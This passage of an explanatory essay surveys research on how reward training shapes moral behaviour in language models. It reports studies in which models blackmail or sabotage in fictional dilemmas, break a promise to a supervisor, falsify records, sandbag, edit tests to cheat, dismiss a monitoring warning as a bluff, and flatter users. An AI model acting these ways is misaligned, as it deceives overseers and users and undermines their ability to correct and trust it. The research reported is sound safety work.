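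U = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player did the same

where κ (kappa) is between 0 and 1. Take the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, which pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 4 to a lone defector. If κ is 0.6 and the opponent cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8. The moral player therefore cooperates, although defecting would pay more. The last term in the formula may count a payoff that nobody ever receives, so this utility doesn't just add up people's actual gains.

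Lu and colleagues used a small set of economic games to train one language model to be self-interested and another to be moral, then asked both about self-driving cars that must choose whom to save. Both models favoured saving more lives. The self-interested model's stated willingness to buy such a car fell when family members would be riding in it, while the moral model's answer did not depend on who the passengers were. The moral model also set lower prices than the self-interested one in a simulated market with two sellers. Broad transfer from a few games is therefore not limited to training on scalar rewards.

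Models can also recognise a norm and still give it little weight. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested nine models in games where the moral choice had a lower payoff. In one, a chief executive could win customers from a rival by misusing private data. All nine models cooperated more often when the games had a moral context than when they had none, but the share of moral choices ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. These models are now old, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The payoffs were also numbers in a prompt, not rewards used to train the models.

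### Human ratings as the reward

The clearest evidence that the effect of a scalar reward depends on the learner's representations comes from a much simpler experiment. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) wrote 50 short descriptions of acts, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate how moral each was from 0 to 100. They used each act's average rating, with a little random variation, as the reward in a bandit task. In a bandit task, a learner repeatedly chooses from a set of options and receives a reward each time, with no further consequences to plan for.

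Each learner also received a fixed table of how similar the acts were to one another. The tables came from different language models, and some resembled people's similarity judgements more than others did. The learner had 1,000 turns to learn about 25 of the acts. It then chose among the other 25 without further learning.

A simplified version shows why similarity matters. Suppose people rate stealing sweets at 10 and repairing a bicycle at 80, and the learner has to predict the rating for stealing a bicycle by weighting these two ratings according to their similarity to the new act:

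| How the learner groups acts | Weight on stealing sweets | Weight on repairing a bicycle | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what the person does | 0.9 | 0.1 | 17 |
| By the object involved | 0.1 | 0.9 | 73 |

Both learners received the same rewards, but only one would avoid stealing the bicycle. Wynn and colleagues found the same pattern across the language models. Learners whose similarities were more human-like chose acts with higher ratings and made fewer immoral choices, both while learning and with the new acts. The results also held for other values, including honesty and fairness. In a simulation with artificial ratings, learners did worse with a sufficiently distorted similarity table than with no table.

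As a control, Wynn and colleagues replaced the moral ratings with the number of characters in each description. Human-like similarities no longer worked best, so they are not better for every learning task.

This experiment shows that when a learner already groups acts roughly as people do, a single number for each act can be enough for it to learn which groups are good and which are bad. This also helps explain how language models can generalise from so few moral rewards. The experiment doesn't show whether reward can create a moral concept, because the learners could not change their similarity tables.

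### Moral concepts inside the network

To find out whether reward adds a concept, researchers can try to decode the concept from a model's internal activity before and after training. They can then alter that activity to test whether the model uses the concept.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested 14 models in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or two, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and measured whether each model was more likely to continue with words like "right" or words like "wrong". They then ran a model on the mocking version, but replaced the output of one attention head with that head's output from the comforting version. An attention head is a component that gathers information from earlier words. If the model's answer moved towards "right", that head had helped to produce the answer.

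In every model, Liga and colleagues selected ten heads that especially affected moral verdicts and tested them on new pairs, some of which concerned other standards, such as etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party) and prudence. The ten heads accounted for the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on the others. Removing them weakened the preference for the better act by a fifth to a quarter on both kinds of pair. On ETHICS, removing them reduced the difference between the model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

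The models therefore rely on these heads, but the heads don't amount to a concept of wrongness. They were about equally important when something good or bad happened to a person without anyone acting well or badly, at least when the prompt left out the word "morally".

The models did distinguish moral matters from etiquette when asked which standard a phrase involved. In 81% to 92% of cases, they gave the highest probability to the standard that human annotators had chosen. In seven of eight models, removing or swapping the internal pattern associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11% and affected other verdicts less or not at all. The models seem to represent something like Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional rules, but it contributes only a little to their verdicts.

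This is good causal evidence that models represent moral matters as a category. It doesn't establish that the category goes beyond pleasure and pain, because mocking a child is both wrong and painful for the child. Pairs that differ only in a promise, like the notebook case, would be a better test.

Liga and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning. The models' verdicts depended on their heads in much the same way before and after, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. So most of the mechanism for judging conduct was already present after training on text. Because instruction tuning usually combines imitation of good answers with reward training, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

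Other studies find internal patterns for particular kinds of moral thinking. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) found separate patterns for questions framed around rules and around consequences. Strengthening one of them raised a Qwen model's accuracy on moral questions from 61.3% to 65.0%, and shifted its answers about as much as rewording the question did. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found patterns for "moral foundations", categories such as care and fairness that psychologists use. Removing the pattern for one foundation did the most damage to the model's writing about that foundation. The paper calls this result preliminary because it did not test the effect of removing an arbitrary pattern. Both experiments test which patterns a trained model uses, but not whether training on rewards produced them.

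Singh's more direct comparison measured how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, on a scale where 1 means identically. Similarity to the original model was about 0.82 after training with a moral reward and 0.98 after training with random rewards. The moral reward therefore changed the model's representations beyond what training alone would have done.

However, another of Singh's results suggests that the reward did not teach the model a new concept. The main benefit of the moral reward was that the model resisted most instructions designed to override its ethics, such as direct orders and appeals to authority, although telling it to play a ruthless fictional character still partly worked. Random rewards did not produce this benefit, but adding one fixed pattern of activity at a single layer reproduced 83% of the benefit on average. One fixed pattern is unlikely to contain a whole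 theory of right and wrong, but it could make a model rely more on moral knowledge it already has.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a study of arithmetic, supports the same conclusion. It concludes that rewarding correct answers improved a model by changing which answers it gave, without changing how it internally represented reasoning errors. However, the two studies measured different things, and findings about arithmetic may not apply to morality.

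For a stricter test, researchers could train two language models, one on ordinary writing and one on writing with every promise removed, then give both the same rewards for keeping their word. If the second model also sorted the cases of the dead friend, the mistaken foreigner and the released promisor correctly, it would have learned the concept from the rewards. Filtering the text would be the hard part, because passages about debts, contracts, appointments and betrayals also involve the idea of a promise.

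### Reasons, advice and stories

If reward mostly strengthens what a model already knows, it matters which knowledge training strengthens. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. Using responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well lowered it to about 3%. The next training set was very different: a user faces an ethical dilemma, and the AI gives thoughtful advice. It matched the improvement from the best training on test-like cases with a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a separate, broader audit.

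| Training | Misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None of these additions | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour only | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of answers | 19% |

The benefit depended largely on the quality of the advice. In the full method, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, most of the benefit disappeared, as the last row shows.

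One explanation is that a good act fits many rules. An AI that declines to blackmail an engineer may be following a rule against coercion, a rule against getting caught, or a habit of refusing in stories that look like tests. Thousands of similar refusals don't show which, just as thousands of ordinary kept promises don't show whether someone is keeping their word or pleasing people. Explaining why the act is good separates these rules by identifying the feature that matters, which a scalar reward for the act alone leaves out.

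Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate text, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards. They also tried choosing training examples by a reward model's scores, which worked even less well than keeping the examples of good behaviour. They suspect that the reward model was bad at evaluating such situations.

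Training on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably also cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and gains of this kind survived later reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which used a different model and different documents, found that the effects of documents about misbehaving AIs tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs. How well these effects last may therefore depend on the texts, the model and the training that follows.

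Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases close to a test can also improve a model's score without making it behave much better elsewhere. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's training included dilemmas like those in the test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

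## Whether models trained on reward follow the norm or the grader

A language model that keeps its promises throughout training may do so because it cares about keeping its word or because it expects its grader to reward it. Both motives can earn the same scores. Researchers long argued about which one reward training tends to produce, and an experiment in 2026 began to distinguish between the two.

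### Turner's argument

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward changes a network but does not necessarily become its goal. Suppose an engineer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the act, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that the button delivers reward, but thoughts about the button never led it to act, so training has not strengthened them. If the robot cares about tidying, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to care about buttons instead.

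Turner argued that training selects as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward as for reward itself, in reply to the common objection that selecting agents that get high reward should produce agents that want reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. Others appealed to proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest return, but those proofs assume that the learner explores widely enough to find every reward. Ignoring that assumption would also imply that anyone who would find a drug rewarding enough must become an addict, even if the drug were on the other side of the world.

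By December 2025, when Turner returned to the question, language models often cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Some readers thought this refuted him. Turner answered that a model can find an unintended way to score well without valuing the score. He pointed out that when Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model in stages to rewrite its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

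Turner gave up his argument that a dominant desire for reward would have to form early in training, before an agent has learned what reward is. Language models are trained on text about reward before reward training begins, so they can have thoughts about it from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts. They may also have picked up the idea that clever AIs pursue reward, and may act on it. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a model that both tries to interfere with the reward signal and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward.

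### Motives that training might favour

*Two notions of a goal*, a reply to Turner, distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes the agent. The distinction supports Turner's argument but does not settle which states a trained network will pursue.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect trained models to pursue something close to reward. A fitness-seeker is an AI that pursues whatever keeps its behaviour selected. It might aim for a high reward for the whole attempt, a high return on its current action, or being the model that developers deploy, even if that means less reward. Such goals are simple and apply to every training task, so training has many chances to strengthen them, whereas a desire to keep promises matters only in tasks that involve a promise. Redwood Research thinks it far from certain that fitness-seekers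 will arise, and notes that a patchwork of narrower motives could score just as well.

Mistakes by the grader could make the reward favour models that predict the grader over models that follow the norm. Suppose promises come up in 100 training tasks, and the grader wrongly rewards breaking the promise in five of them. A model that always keeps its promises earns 95 points, while one that correctly predicts the grader earns 100. With a perfect grader, both earn 100, and the reward does not favour either. Turner's reply about selection is therefore strongest when the reward is accurate. Even with a faulty grader, though, a model could earn the last five points by learning when to make exceptions, without modelling the grader.

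Redwood Research suggests looking for reward-seekers with an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training inside an isolated system. A model that wants reward now should set its reward to the maximum, while one that wants to stay deployed would probably decline because its developers might replace it if it misbehaved. The test works only if the model believes the offer.

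### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They measure it by changing that belief.

The easiest way to test whether a model follows the grader would be to describe the grader's preferences in the prompt, but models often suspect a test. In one version, GPT-5.5 moved towards the grader's preferred coding style by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. When the prompt included one more line hinting at a hidden purpose, the model moved away from that style by 9 and 5 points.

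The researchers instead trained models to predict the text of invented articles, memos and textbooks, written as though certain claims about graders were true. The coding experiments used about 4,600 documents for each preference. The documents described what graders and others reward, but not how AI models respond, so a model could not simply copy behaviour described in them.

A belief about the grader alone would be hard to interpret, because a model might infer that other people share the grader's preference. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional European law on coding style. It concluded that the leadership must want everyone to obey the law. Højmark and colleagues therefore put the grader in conflict with somebody else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers one behaviour and that, say, OpenAI's leadership prefers the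 opposite. Another copy learns the reverse. Then

grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

If 80% of a model's programs use double quotation marks when the grader prefers them, and 30% do when the leadership prefers them, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that followed the leadership's preference would have a negative gap.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please users, one to please graders and one to please the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's leaning. That explanation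 is plausible, but the test still did not always give the expected result.

### The supervisor's promise

The most relevant experiment used two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities and before any safety training. The model had to write a program but lacked permission to use the editing tool it needed. To get permission, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool. It could then keep the promise and admit failure, or break it and finish the program.

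One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the opposite. The researchers ran about 300 attempts in each condition:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
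| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a second test, the model could falsify records to avoid a penalty. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing, so this belief about the grader did not corrupt an honest model. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did make the model keep its word. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets made honesty more prominent in the model's thinking.

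The gap also measures the grader's influence relative to the leadership's, so it could have grown because the grader influenced the late checkpoint more or because the leadership influenced it less. Experiments on coding style help distinguish these explanations.

### Loops and quotation marks

For these experiments, the researchers chose three coding style choices with no right answer: whether to build a list with a loop or a more compact expression, which quotation marks to use, and whether a program should handle errors or stop. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law against one another in every pairing. To do this, they separately trained 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

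On average, the grader's advantage over each of the other three grew during reinforcement learning, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The grader could have gained influence, or the other three could all have lost similar amounts of it. The first explanation is simpler, and it fits the models' written reasoning, where they mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's. The trend was clear on short tasks and on the promise task, but results were mixed on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises.

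Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming problems, where both learned to cheat by editing the tests that scored them. In the choice between loops and compact expressions, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so training that rewarded cheating seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general.

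One rival explanation is that later checkpoints use the documents more. All four o3 checkpoints could answer direct questions about them, but the late one mentioned them more often while working. In the longest fifth of its reasoning on ten of the task sets, the share of attempts mentioning them rose from about 1% to 11%. The researchers repeated the analysis using only attempts where the model correctly recalled someone's preference. The grader gap still grew overall, but this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts on each of those ten sets. Better recall probably explains some of the gap's growth, but not all of it.

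The late checkpoint may also have become more attentive to programming standards and associated graders with them. The researchers suggest a test that pits the grader against Python's official style guide, but have not run it. They also warn that the o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and that training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. They needed many attempts to get the method working, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the test failed.

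### Knowing what a promise is

The late checkpoint evidently represents the concept of a promise and the norm against breaking one, but neither stopped it from breaking a promise in one attempt, which the researchers selected as a striking example. It planned to make the promise and then use the tool. Its reasoning described this as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and noted that OpenAI's leadership regards any broken commitment as a serious failure. The model then carried out the plan.

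Its behaviour resembles what inferential hedonism predicts, with beliefs about reward in place of beliefs about pleasure. The two copies acted differently, although training on the documents had neither rewarded nor penalised them for breaking promises. Reinforcement hedonism would not predict this difference, because both copies had the same history of rewards.

Reward-seeking resembles hedonism only in part. A grader's score need not be pleasant for the model, and the model need not want it for its own sake. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model might seek approval to avoid modification or to gain influence later, and they count this as reward-seeking too. Hedonism is also a claim about all of an agent's ultimate desires. A witness who lies for a bribe is not necessarily a hedonist, and may value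 honesty, though less than the money. Similarly, the experiment shows that expected reward can outweigh a promise in this model, but not that the model gives the promise no weight.

The experiment also does not refute Turner's prediction. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually left the task unfinished. It might have preferred reward to finishing the task, but a model that valued keeping its word would do the same. The choice also did not involve tampering with the reward signal. The result does support his concession, because it suggests that a model that already knows about graders can learn to act on that knowledge.

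A third set of documents would test more directly whether the promise matters to the model apart from the grader's score. They could imply that the grader scores only the program's layout, and that nobody, including the grader, checks whether the model is honest or finishes the task. This would resemble the promise to burn a dead friend's notebook. A model that valued promises would have a reason to keep its word, but one that cared only about the grader would have no reason to keep it or break it.

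### From checkpoints to released models

OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it, so the 87% figure is not an estimate of how often the released model breaks promises. Researchers at OpenAI compared the late checkpoint with the released model on several tests. They recorded misconduct and what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the model:

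| Test | Misconduct, late checkpoint | Misconduct, released o3 | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records under pressure | 95.2% | 0.7% | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose when a high score would block its deployment | 1.7% | 10.8% | 23.5% | 54.5% |

On the first test, misconduct almost disappeared. The released model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about graders. The researchers could not yet tell which. On the second test, both misconduct and metagaming increased.

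*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test that gives the model an instruction about which number to produce and a hint that the grader rewards something else. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or released o3, however the researchers worded the instruction. It sometimes did so even after a warning that people would read its reasoning, and it often concluded that the warning was a bluff. One commenter on the post argues that safety training mostly made o3 ignore such hints for the right reasons. Another replies that released o3 still cheats on some tasks, and behaves better partly because it recognises when it is being tested.

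o3 is now several generations old. Højmark and colleagues cite signs of similar tendencies in newer models, including Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader. Steering the model against this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which is good evidence that the model was using it. But it does not reveal whether Fable 5 would break a promise for a higher score. The o3 results are better evidence of what capability training can do when nothing counteracts it than of how today's released models behave.

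### When approval entered the reward

A released model can also drift from a norm because its developers changed the reward. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* calls its answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

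OpenAI trains its models on a combination of rewards, including rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and said that the model's memory of past conversations may sometimes have made the sycophancy worse.

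A small change in weights can be enough to reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9:

| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

With these invented figures, flattery earns more reward than candour once user ratings make up more than a quarter of the total, even though candour still scores higher on the main signal.

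OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent this. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The users' approval was weak evidence that the update was safe to release, because such approval was part of what the model had learned to earn. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky.

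GPT-4o could have failed this way without thinking about its grader or having any belief about thumbs-up ratings, since the change in reward may be enough to explain the failure. Beliefs do matter in explaining the late o3 checkpoint's behavior, because it broke its promise in a test where nobody was rewarding it.

The model may also have kept its concept of candour. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that GPT-4o receives before each conversation, which OpenAI says reduced much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. If new instructions could make the model less sycophantic without retraining, it probably still had much of what it needed to answer candidly.
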